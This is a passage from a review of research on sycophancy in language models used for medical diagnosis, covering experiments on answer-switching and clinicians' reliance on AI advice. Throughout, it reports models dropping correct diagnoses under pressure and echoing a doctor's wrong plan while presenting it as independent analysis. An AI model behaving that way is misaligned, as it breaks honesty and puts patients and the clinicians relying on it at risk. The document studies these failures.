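Most of these experiments report how often a model changes its answer, which can include changes it would have made without the user's objection. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They replayed each conversation with and without the objection, then subtracted the changes that happened without it.

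Some objections stated the opposite opinion, and others challenged the answer without offering an alternative. The table shows, in percentage points, how much a fairly confident opinion and a mild challenge increased switching on 240 short moral problems.

| Model | Opposite opinion | Challenge only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
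| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

How easily an opinion swayed a model barely predicted how easily a challenge would. Claude Opus 5 barely responded to either. If diagnoses work the same way, "I think it's heart failure" could mislead some models and "Are you sure it's a clot?" could mislead others, so a test that used only one of these sentences would miss the risk from the other.

Huang and Zhang also measured uncertainty by repeating each question 21 times. The rate at which opinions changed answers was on average 39.7 points higher when the repeated answers had been mixed than when they had been unanimous. The difference was almost as large for mild challenges (36.5 points), even though a challenge gives the model no reasons. A model that is close to undecided will switch under almost any pressure, which supports the earlier point that switching more when unsure is not a sign of reasonable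 updating.

Huang and Zhang used arithmetic problems with known solutions to tell whether a model that changed its answer was correcting a mistake or giving in to the user. When users objected, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and after most kinds of objection at least 85 per cent of its reworked answers were correct. It gave up wrong answers far more readily than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 often switched without showing any new work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. Counting only how often the models switched would hide this difference, which matters in diagnosis because a doctor would want a second reader to recheck the work when challenged, as Sonnet often did.

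Agreement with a user's correct claims can also differ inside a model from agreement with incorrect ones. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on simple sums and facts that they demonstrably knew. The two kinds of agreement produced almost the same internal signal early in processing, but the signals later separated, and the researchers could strengthen or weaken one kind with little effect on the other. A developer might therefore be able to reduce agreement with wrong diagnoses without making the model dispute right ones.

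It also complicates the comparison with the nurse who sees the swollen calf and keeps quiet. Vennemeyer and colleagues' results suggest that a model can register that a claim is wrong and still repeat it, but in Wang and colleagues' small models, the user's opinion seemed to prevent a preference for the correct answer from forming. Both studies used questions with short, settled answers, and in a difficult case a model may have no correct diagnosis to suppress.

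### An experiment with diagnostic cases

The evidence so far favours different explanations in different settings. When nobody has offered an opinion, as in triage, models rely on the main complaint and make poor use of the rest of the information, which is close to anchoring. Deference fits best when a model shifts its answer more in response to "I believe" than to "they believe", or when it drops an answer that its instructions confirm. Reasonable updating probably explains some of the agreement with experts when a model is unsure, but none of these studies shows that models give an opinion the weight it deserves. A diagnosis in the chart is the hardest case to classify, because it is good evidence but models may also follow it for its authority.

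An experiment could separate the three explanations by varying both who the speaker is and what they know. Researchers would give a model cases in which the final diagnosis is certain and ask for the probability of each possible cause. They would then add one sentence about heart failure and ask again in a new conversation. In some versions the sentence would only mention the disease, for example by saying that a neighbour has it. In others, it would say that a doctor who examined the patient suspects heart failure. That doctor would be either the user or an equally qualified colleague, and the prompt would also give the doctor's record at telling heart failure from a clot.

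For the breathless woman, the probability of heart failure starts at 33 per cent. If a doctor who is right nine times out of ten, whichever disease the patient has, suggests heart failure, the odds should be multiplied by nine, provided the doctor's judgment is independent of the findings already in the prompt. The odds should stay the same if the doctor is right only half the time.

| Added sentence | Anchoring | Social deference to the user | Reasonable updating |
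|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour has heart failure | Rises | Stays at 33% | Stays at 33% |
| A colleague, right 90% of the time, suspects it | Rises | Stays near 33% | Rises to 82% |
| The user, right 90% of the time, suspects it | Rises by the same amount | Rises | Rises to 82% |
| The user, right 50% of the time, suspects it | Rises by the same amount | Rises by the same amount | Stays at 33% |

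Real models would probably show a mixture, so the sizes of the shifts would matter more than their direction. The researchers should put the sentence at the start of some prompts and the end of others to see whether position matters. Heart failure should be the correct diagnosis in some cases, because otherwise a model that ignored every suggestion would look perfect. To test later challenges, they could add the sentence after the model's first answer and compare the result with a plain request to reconsider. Huang and Zhang made this comparison by deleting objections.

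Another version could present the colleague's suspicion as an entry in the chart. If the user's opinion distorted the answer but the chart entry did not, doctors could avoid much of the problem by leaving their own diagnosis out of the question. If the chart entry distorted it just as much, they would have to remove that too, withholding a usually correct diagnosis from the model.

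## Does an agreeable model make a clinician's error worse?

If a model agrees with the breathless woman's doctor that the diagnosis is heart failure, the doctor keeps treating heart failure, as she would have done without asking. The model has failed to help, but it is less clear that it has done harm.

An agreeable model could do harm in three ways. It might leave out a clot that it would have listed from the findings alone, so the doctor misses a correction. It might repeat her plan as if it had reached it independently. Or its agreement might make her more confident, so that she pays less attention when the patient fails to improve. Missing a correction leaves her worse off than a doctor with an independent adviser, while false reassurance could leave her worse off than a doctor with no adviser. Researchers know much more about how a doctor's opinion changes the model's answer than about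 how that answer then affects the doctor.

### Losing a correct diagnosis

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight language models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Some configurations reasoned for longer than others before answering. Each configuration worked on every case 20 times from the findings alone, 20 times with an expert's notes, and 20 times with the notes of an imaginary clinician who had missed the diagnosis.

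The researchers drew on the journal's discussion of the case for the expert's notes, which listed possible diagnoses, including the right one, and sensible next steps. They made the flawed notes by deleting the right diagnosis and replacing the next steps with ones an inexperienced clinician might suggest. They told the models to analyse each case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

The models listed the right diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average with the flawed notes than with the findings alone. The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations, but its size varied greatly.

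| Model | Change in how often the list included the right diagnosis (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | −10.4 |
| GPT-5 at higher reasoning settings | −1.7 to −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.6 to −4.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.7 to +0.2 |

The expert's notes raised the average by 20.4 points. But the expert's list included the right diagnosis, so a model could improve just by copying the list. Lopez and colleagues could not separate copying from better reasoning, so the two averages don't show that models learn more from good notes than they lose from bad ones.

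The flawed notes were also a fairly mild test. They left out the right diagnosis but gave no reasons against it, and a model got credit for including it anywhere on a list of three to seven diagnoses. The breathless woman's doctor names one wrong diagnosis and asks for agreement, which may hurt a model's accuracy more.

Newer models still abandon correct answers under this kind of pressure, at least from patients. When the simulated patients in Manoranjan and colleagues' experiment insisted on a wrong diagnosis that closely resembled the right one, the models adopted it in 32.1 per cent of conversations. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted it in only 15.7 per cent but changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5 per cent. In about a quarter of the conversations, then, it switched to a diagnosis the patient had not suggested, a change that a test counting only agreement would miss.

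### When the doctor's plan comes back to her

Lopez and colleagues were mainly concerned with content steering, in which a model absorbs a clinician's diagnoses or plans into output that it presents as its own analysis. A doctor and a model will often list the same things independently, so they counted only the overlap beyond what the model produced from the findings alone. With the expert's notes, the share of answers that matched at least three diagnoses in the notes rose from 65.8 to 93.5 per cent. For next steps, it rose from 20.3 to 53.8 per cent. GPT-4o's answers also moved closer to notes that real clinicians had written for an earlier trial.

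Agreement is harder to spot when the model doesn't state it. If the model replies "I agree", the doctor knows that it has seen her opinion, but if it returns a ranked list with her diagnosis of heart failure at the top and calls it an independent assessment, she may take it for a second opinion.

Models can repeat dangerous plans in the same way. Clinicians rated how much each of 246 flawed next steps could harm a patient. The table shows the share of these steps that appeared in at least one of a model's 20 answers after it read the flawed notes. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro ran on their high reasoning settings.

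| Worst likely harm | Average of all 21 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 89.8% | 59.3% | 39.0% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 87.9% | 48.5% | 34.3% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 90.2% | 37.7% | 31.1% |
| Death | 32.1% | 77.8% | 25.9% | 11.1% |

A doctor who asked only once would see fewer of these steps. On average, 5.3 per cent of the potentially fatal steps appeared in more than half of a model's answers, but for GPT-4o the figure was 29.6 per cent.

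Reading the clinician's notes increased the overlap between GPT-4o's answers and the harmful steps by 34.2 percentage points, but the increase for Gemini 3 Pro was at most 0.51 points. So content steering explains much of GPT-4o's repetition but very little of Gemini's. Gemini apparently would have suggested many of those steps without the notes.

Because the answers are inconsistent, software could ask a model the same question 20 times and show the doctor only the steps that appear in more than half of the answers. In these tests, that would have removed most of the harmful steps and kept 73.1 per cent of the helpful ones.

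### Telling the model that the doctor is unsure

A simpler remedy is to add a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's notes. Lopez and colleagues tested this with three models, and also tried telling the models that the user was inexperienced. GPT-5 without reasoning had listed the right diagnosis 75.5 per cent of the time from the findings alone and 65.1 per cent with the flawed notes. The statement of uncertainty closed that gap, and the models still gained a lot from the expert's notes.

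Across the three models, 24.2 per cent of the moderately harmful steps appeared in more than half of the answers without these prompts, and 1.2 per cent did with them. The prompts did less to reduce potentially fatal steps. GPT-5 repeated 40.7 per cent of those at least once without any of the prompts, and between 37.0 and 51.9 per cent with the prompts.

A doctor who is confidently wrong won't think to say that she is unsure, and doctors' confidence is often a poor guide to their accuracy. But software could add that statement to every question, since the statement did not stop the models from using good notes.

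Prompts do not always work so well. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang simulated patients who clung to a wrong explanation of their symptoms. Accuracy fell by about 7 to 39 percentage points in six older models, and three kinds of cautionary instruction helped only a little. A separate reasoning model that read the finished conversation and made the diagnosis recovered much of the lost accuracy. That model may have been better at diagnosis, so the result does not show that separating the conversation from the diagnosis caused the improvement.

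For very agreeable models, Lopez and colleagues also recommend that clinicians get the model's list before they tell it their own.

### What a model's change of mind is worth

Sometimes a model disagrees at first and the doctor argues back. To simulate this, Lopez and colleagues took conversations in which the model had the right diagnosis on its list and asked it to choose the most likely diagnosis. A simulated clinician then argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly.

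| Model | Gave up a wrong diagnosis for the right one | Gave up the right diagnosis for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about 100 patients, and each is right about 50. If she argues with GPT-4o, it switches to her view on all 50 patients she is right about and on 48 or 49 of the 50 she is wrong about. Its agreement therefore raises the chance that she is right only from 50 to 51 per cent (a likelihood ratio of about 1.03). A reasoning version of GPT-5 switches on 13 or 14 of the patients she is right about and on about three of those she is wrong about, so its agreement raises the chance to about 81 per cent (a likelihood ratio of about 4).

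However, GPT-5 also keeps its answer for about 36 of the 50 patients the doctor is right about. When it keeps its answer, she still has a 44 per cent chance of being right, so its disagreement gives her little reason to change her mind. A hospital that chose a model only for its resistance to wrong arguments could end up with one that also resists good ones.

These calculations are rough because the two rates for each model come from different cases. A model probably starts out right on the easier cases, where it is also more confident, and wrong on the harder ones. Part of the difference between GPT-5's two rates may therefore reflect its confidence rather than how well it judged the clinician's argument. The rates also leave out conversations in which the clinician and the model agreed from the start, which may be when an agreeable model reassures the clinician most.

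The effect of the clinician's wording also depends on the model. GPT-5 without reasoning accepted the wrong diagnosis 45.7 per cent of the time when the clinician gave reasons for it and 16.5 per cent when the clinician merely stated it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the wrong diagnosis less often with reasons (42.9 per cent) than without them (73.9 per cent). Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine reasons critically but treat a bare statement as an expert's verdict, though they did not test this.

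Nearly all the models were harder to persuade when a diagnosis was implausible, but GPT-4o still accepted 78.5 per cent of diagnoses that only an inexperienced clinician would have considered. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that GPT-4o also adopted a physician's wrong answer more often when the physician was senior. Such a model may therefore be least likely to correct a consultant, even when the consultant is the one who most needs correcting.

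### Growing surer without getting nearer the truth

Even a perfectly logical person can gain false confidence from an agreeable adviser. Take someone who is trying to find the rule behind some sets of three numbers and thinks two rules are equally likely. The broad rule allows any three even numbers, and the narrow rule allows only even numbers that go up by two. Suppose one in ten sets that fit the broad rule also fits the narrow one.

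She tells a chatbot that she favours the narrow rule, and it offers 8, 10, 12. If it had picked this set at random from those the true rule allows, the set would be ten times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one. Her odds on the narrow rule should then move from 1:1 to 10:1, or about 91 per cent. But if the chatbot chose the set to fit her guess, it could have offered the same set under either rule, and her odds should stay at 1:1. If she doesn't know the chatbot is fitting sets to her guess, a second such set takes her to 100:1.

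If half of 100 such people guess each rule, and a chatbot gives each person a random example from the rule they guessed, the 50 who guessed the narrow rule all become 91 per cent sure of it. Of the other 50, 45 see a set that doesn't fit the narrow rule and become certain of the broad one, while five see a set that fits both and become 91 per cent sure of the narrow one. Everyone is now surer than before, but the group's average probability for the narrow rule is still 50 per cent, because 55 people put it at 91 per cent and 45 put it at zero. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths prove that this average stays the same however many rules people are considering.

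They also tested the idea with a version of Wason's number puzzle in which the true rule was "even numbers". They recruited 557 people online, showed them the numbers 2, 4 and 6, and had a chatbot supply two more sets. After each set, people guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be correct.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
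|---|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot, with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People found the rule five times as often with random examples as with the default chatbot. The default chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. With a chatbot instructed to flatter people, but not told how to choose examples, 11.8 per cent found the rule.

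The default chatbot raised people's confidence by only about five points. It did more harm by failing to lower their confidence, since most people started with a wrong guess and random examples usually exposed the mistake. The breathless woman's doctor might likewise miss a reason to doubt the diagnosis, without feeling any surer of it than before.

Naveed and Fain (2026) found something similar in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, in which 200 people discussed policy questions with a chatbot. People were more likely to lose confidence if the chatbot had instructions to put accuracy before agreement than if it had none, but they changed their opinions about equally often.

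Batista and Griffiths did not include a group without a chatbot, so their experiment cannot show whether people would have done better on their own. Also, 16.1 per cent of people shown random examples dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent of those shown examples that fitted their guesses. This could hardly explain such a large difference in confidence.

### Slanted advice that still helped

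Results were more reassuring in an experiment with a much wider range of tasks. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money or deciding how much to give a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning, then made some decisions alone and others after about three minutes with a chatbot.

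The chatbot was sycophantic, as 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Yet it drew people away from their leanings. After a conversation, the gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, smaller than when they decided alone. On tasks with a correct answer, people also made smaller errors. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 per cent thought the chatbot would push people further apart.

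Conlon and Schwardmann told another version of the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leanings, which raised the share of considerations supporting those leanings to 77 per cent. People's choices were then about as far apart as when they decided alone, so the extra sycophancy removed the chatbot's benefit but did not make people more extreme.

Their explanation is that users discount the flattery they expect. Consistent with this, the ordinary chatbot moved people who used AI at least weekly further from their leanings than it moved less frequent users. This evidence is indirect, because frequent users may differ in other ways and nobody measured how much flattery people expected.

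A smaller gap between people is not necessarily an improvement, since someone who leaned toward the right answer can also be drawn away from it. Confidence rose along with accuracy on the tasks with correct answers, so some of the increase may have been justified. But confidence also rose on matters of preference, where accuracy can't be checked.

### Which experiment does diagnosis resemble?

Batista and Griffiths compared an ordinary chatbot with a less biased one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. Both results could therefore hold for doctors, who might do better with an agreeable model than with none, and better still with an independent one.

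Diagnosis will be more like the 30 tasks if the model's reply includes something the doctor had not considered. More than a third of the considerations in that experiment went against the person's leaning. A reply that ranks heart failure first but adds that a single swollen calf could mean a clot might still save the breathless woman, even if the model ranked heart failure higher because her doctor favours it. If the doctor asks only what supports heart failure, and the model lists only that, the doctor is like someone collecting number sets that fit her guess. How often a model leaves the right diagnosis off its list is therefore a better measure of danger than how warmly it agrees.

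It also matters whether doctors can recognise a model's tendency to agree and allow for it. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students fix faulty machine-learning programs with the help of two chatbots, one of which was instructed to support their mistaken ideas. With that chatbot, students achieved on average 4.8 per cent of the possible improvement, compared with 49.3 per cent with the other. Yet 71 per cent said they noticed no difference between the two. The supportive chatbot was designed to be more sycophantic than an ordinary one, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary chatbots, but most students' failure to notice the difference counts against the idea that people correct for flattery.

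Doctors could find it especially hard to discover how readily a model agrees with them. When their own views steer the content of its answer, they can't tell which parts came from them, and they often don't learn how their patients fared.

On the other hand, doctors know far more about their subject than the students did. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people in which fluent explanations from an AI skin-diagnosis tool swayed laypeople whether or not the tool was right. The effect was much weaker, but still present, in people with clinical training.

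A doctor can also check the model's answer against the patient. People in the number experiment saw only the examples that the chatbot gave them, whereas the breathless woman's doctor can go back and compare her patient's calves. But a doctor who has closed prematurely has stopped looking, so agreement may do the most harm when the doctor is already least likely to check.

### When clinicians and software make the same mistake

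Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to*, a response to other researchers' comments, reanalysed an experiment in which 109 clinicians judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. The clinicians first judged the lesions alone, then judged them again at least two weeks later with advice from an image classifier that had not seen their answers. When the clinician was wrong and the classifier agreed, the clinician kept the wrong diagnosis in 131 of 150 judgments (87 per cent). When the classifier correctly disagreed, the clinician kept the wrong diagnosis in 160 of 359 (45 per cent).

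The clinicians were wrong in 509 of 1,508 judgments on their own and in 413 with the classifier's advice. As a rough estimate, they would have been wrong about 512 times if the classifier had agreed with every diagnosis and they had responded as they did when it really agreed. They would have lost the whole benefit of the advice but been about as accurate as they were on their own.

A 2020 study, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, measured confidence, which that estimate does not cover. Dermatologists' average confidence rose only from 65.0 to 66.8 per cent when they saw a classifier's advice, but agreement and disagreement from the classifier had opposite effects. When both were wrong, the dermatologists kept their diagnosis 99 per cent of the time. The study is the closest evidence that agreement affects clinicians' confidence, but the classifier had judged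 the images separately, so its agreement deserved some weight.

Wrong advice can also make clinicians more confident. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, the share of skin lesions that general practitioners diagnosed correctly fell by 24 percentage points after they saw wrong advice supposedly from an AI, while their confidence rose by 5.7 points.

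Language models can make wrong advice more convincing by citing sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing a model's answer with its citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But when physicians were right at first and the model was wrong, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no citation supported the model, and in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. A model that finds respectable sources for a doctor's own wrong diagnosis might be just as convincing, though the study didn't test that.

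No trial seems to have followed the whole sequence in which a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis, a model changes its answer to match, and the doctor becomes more confident and makes a worse decision. Lopez and colleagues measured how the model's answers changed but did not show those answers to clinicians. Chanda and colleagues studied how clinicians responded to a model, but the model had not seen the clinicians' answers. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT. Those who received flawed suggestions scored lower, but the researchers had inserted the errors.

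To test the whole sequence, researchers could have doctors record a diagnosis and their confidence in it, then randomly assign them to a model that sees the diagnosis, a model that sees only the findings, or no model. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) used part of this design in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, in which pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, first alone and then with AI, sometimes under time pressure. Comparing the two models on diagnostic cases would show how many corrections doctors lose by sharing their opinion. Comparing the model that sees the diagnosis with no model would show whether its agreement makes mistaken doctors less likely to order a test that could reveal the error.

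## Do clinicians listen to decision support that disagrees with them?

Suppose the breathless woman's doctor gives a model only the findings, and it rates a clot as more likely than heart failure. This helps her only if the doctor takes the answer seriously enough to order a scan. With another patient the model will be wrong, and the doctor should ignore it.

### Four outcomes behind one acceptance rate

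When a clinician and a tool disagree and one of them is right, the clinician can err by rejecting right advice, which researchers call under-reliance, or by taking wrong advice, which they call over-reliance. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's advice without enough checking. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

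An overall acceptance rate does not measure that ability. In a hypothetical example, two doctors each disagree with a tool about 100 patients. For each doctor, the tool is right in 60 cases and the doctor in the other 40.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Takes right advice | 50 | 30 |
| Rejects right advice | 10 | 30 |
| Takes wrong advice | 10 | 30 |
| Rejects wrong advice | 30 | 10 |
| Share of advice accepted | 60% | 60% |
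| Patients with the right diagnosis at the end | 80 | 40 |

Both doctors accept 60 per cent of the advice. Doctor A does better than either she or the tool would have done alone, but Doctor B gets no benefit from the tool.

Real people can be closer to Doctor B. In the experiment *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode 30.5 per cent of an AI's advice, and about two thirds of what they overrode was correct. In one of the four conditions, they followed correct advice 67.8 per cent of the time and wrong advice 56.2 per cent. In another, both figures were about nine percentage points higher, so people followed more of the advice but were not much better at telling good advice from bad.

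### Recent trials on written and simulated cases

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, three quarters of them kidney specialists. Fifty-three of the doctors saw a suggestion from GPT-5 after giving their own answer. Their final top three diagnoses included the right one in 57.5 per cent of cases, compared with 37.2 per cent for doctors without AI and 77.1 per cent for GPT-5 alone.

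The doctors did worse than GPT-5 largely because they rejected good advice. When they were wrong and GPT-5 was right, they corrected themselves in 85 of 178 cases (48 per cent). Bentegeac and colleagues also report that doctors changed only one of 69 right answers to a wrong one after a wrong suggestion. But 69 is about the number of right first answers in the whole AI group, so it probably includes many cases in which GPT-5 was right too. The advice therefore did little damage, but the figure doesn't measure how well doctors resist wrong advice.

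On the dermatology questions in Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians accepted correct advice in 110 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong (64 per cent) and rejected wrong advice in 31 of the 48 where they had been right (65 per cent). They could distinguish correct advice from wrong advice to some extent, but they gave up a right answer about a third of the time when the model contradicted it.

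Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether doctors should consult a model before or after forming their own view. Seventy American doctors worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers instructed to compare its reasoning with the doctor's and criticise each diagnosis. Doctors who started with the model's analysis scored 85 per cent on average. Those who began by answering alone averaged 75 per cent, which rose to 82 per cent after they consulted the model.

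The three-point difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, though the trial could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. Doctors who consulted it afterwards improved their score on those items in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

The trial does not isolate the effect of timing, because the doctors who answered first also pasted their answers into the model. In a sample of 58 cases, the model listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had seen them and 3 per cent when it had not. Some of the disadvantage of consulting the model second may therefore come from the model repeating the doctor's diagnoses, rather than from the doctor's reluctance to change them. A third group, who answered first but showed the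 model only the findings, would have separated the two effects.

Wrong advice can mislead even doctors trained to evaluate it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial with planted errors. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians' leading diagnosis was right 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the others. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about twice the overall drop.

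A doctor can also give the same wrong answer as a tool without having followed it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors talk to simulated patients while an AI assistant listened. The assistant made suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors could see them only in some. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8 per cent of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8 per cent of the time if not. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounted for at most about 17 percentage points of the agreement, and that difference was not statistically significant. The rest came from cases that misled both the doctor and the assistant.

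### Trials with real patients

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied 21 community health workers at two Nigerian clinics. The workers drafted a plan for each patient, read a model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient and later judged both versions without knowing which was which. The workers changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients, but the physicians judged the revised plans little or no better than the drafts.

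The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the workers followed about a third of them. They were only slightly better than chance at picking the recommendations that brought their plan closer to the physician's. In one case, the recommendation was to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment. The worker deleted the test and kept the drug, and the patient did have malaria.

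In Kenya, a tool called AI Consult reads clinicians' notes as they write them and shows a red alert when something looks wrong or harmful. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinician who credits it with a diagnosis she would otherwise have missed: "That child would have just gone home." *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested the tool with 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 per cent of them safe and appropriate. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The experts considered the officers' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6 per cent of cases.

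Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. With so few failures, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), an earlier review by some of the same researchers, suggests that clinicians using the same tool can adopt harmful advice and fail to act on useful advice. Physicians examined 1,469 records from the tool's first version and found 115 harmful recommendations, 67 of which the clinicians had adopted at least partly. The clinicians' own notes often contained risks, and the model nearly always addressed the problem, but the clinicians removed or reduced the risk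 in only about one case in five. The two adoption rates are only roughly comparable, because adding an unnecessary drug is easier than rethinking a diagnosis. The reviewers found no patients whom the harmful advice had hurt.

### What earlier trials had found

The first well-known trial with a language model showed almost no benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave doctors their usual resources, either with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 doctors had median scores of 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while the model alone scored 16 points above the doctors without access. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and found a larger benefit. They attribute it to how they instructed the model, but their doctors also had more experience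 with generative AI. Only 8 per cent had never used it, compared with 32 per cent in the 2024 trial.

Clinicians can also follow decision support too readily. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, recommendations from a deliberately biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied how radiologists combine an AI's predictions with their own readings, and found that seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own information, although both came partly from the same image, which makes agreement between the two seem like stronger evidence than it is. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists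 can correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case to either a person or the AI, not both.

### Why do clinicians make both mistakes?

A clinician who can't tell whether advice is right will sometimes reject right advice and accept wrong advice. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that more experienced clinicians tend to trust AI less. This is sensible for the group as a whole, since they have less to gain from it. But individual clinicians often could not tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

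In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians disagreed with an image classifier 499 times and accepted its diagnosis in 395 of those cases, nearly always correctly. Professors were more sceptical than residents, accepting it 66 per cent of the time, compared with at least 80 per cent for residents. But when professors rejected the classifier's diagnosis, their own final answer was right in only 11 of 26 cases.

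The doctor's own knowledge probably affects both whether they dismiss advice and whether they give way to it. A doctor who is sure of heart failure can easily think of reasons to dismiss a clot, while one who suspects a clot but can't say why has few arguments against a fluent reply in favour of heart failure. Doctors' confidence is often a poor guide to their accuracy, so they can't rely on it to decide when to give way.

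### Is advice more persuasive when it agrees?

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, showed mental health professionals and psychology students recommendations from a mock AI system. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendations more when these matched their first diagnosis. Those who rated their own expertise highly were especially sceptical of contrary advice. *‘Just like I thought’* found the same preference among Dutch police officers using a mock system for predicting crime. The difference in trust is more informative than the difference in acceptance, because people can be expected to accept advice they already agree with.

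Trusting an adviser who agrees with you can be reasonable, because if you are usually right, that adviser is probably a good one. A better test of bias is whether people give the same kind of advice more weight when it is close to their own view. Rosbach and colleagues ran this test with their 28 pathology experts, who saw the AI's estimates of tumour cells two weeks after giving their own. The researchers modelled each final estimate as a weighted mix of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. They considered only cases where the expert was wrong both times, and counted the AI's estimate as close if it was within 15 percentage points of the expert's first estimate and wrong in the same direction.

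| | AI's estimate close | AI's estimate far away |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Experts relied more on the AI, and felt surer, when it made the same mistake they did. The weights probably exaggerate the effect, because when two estimates are close, we can't easily tell which one the final answer followed. A simpler measure, which compares how far experts moved from their own estimate with how far they remained from the AI's, differed less (0.55 against 0.49). Discounting an estimate very far from one's own can also be reasonable.

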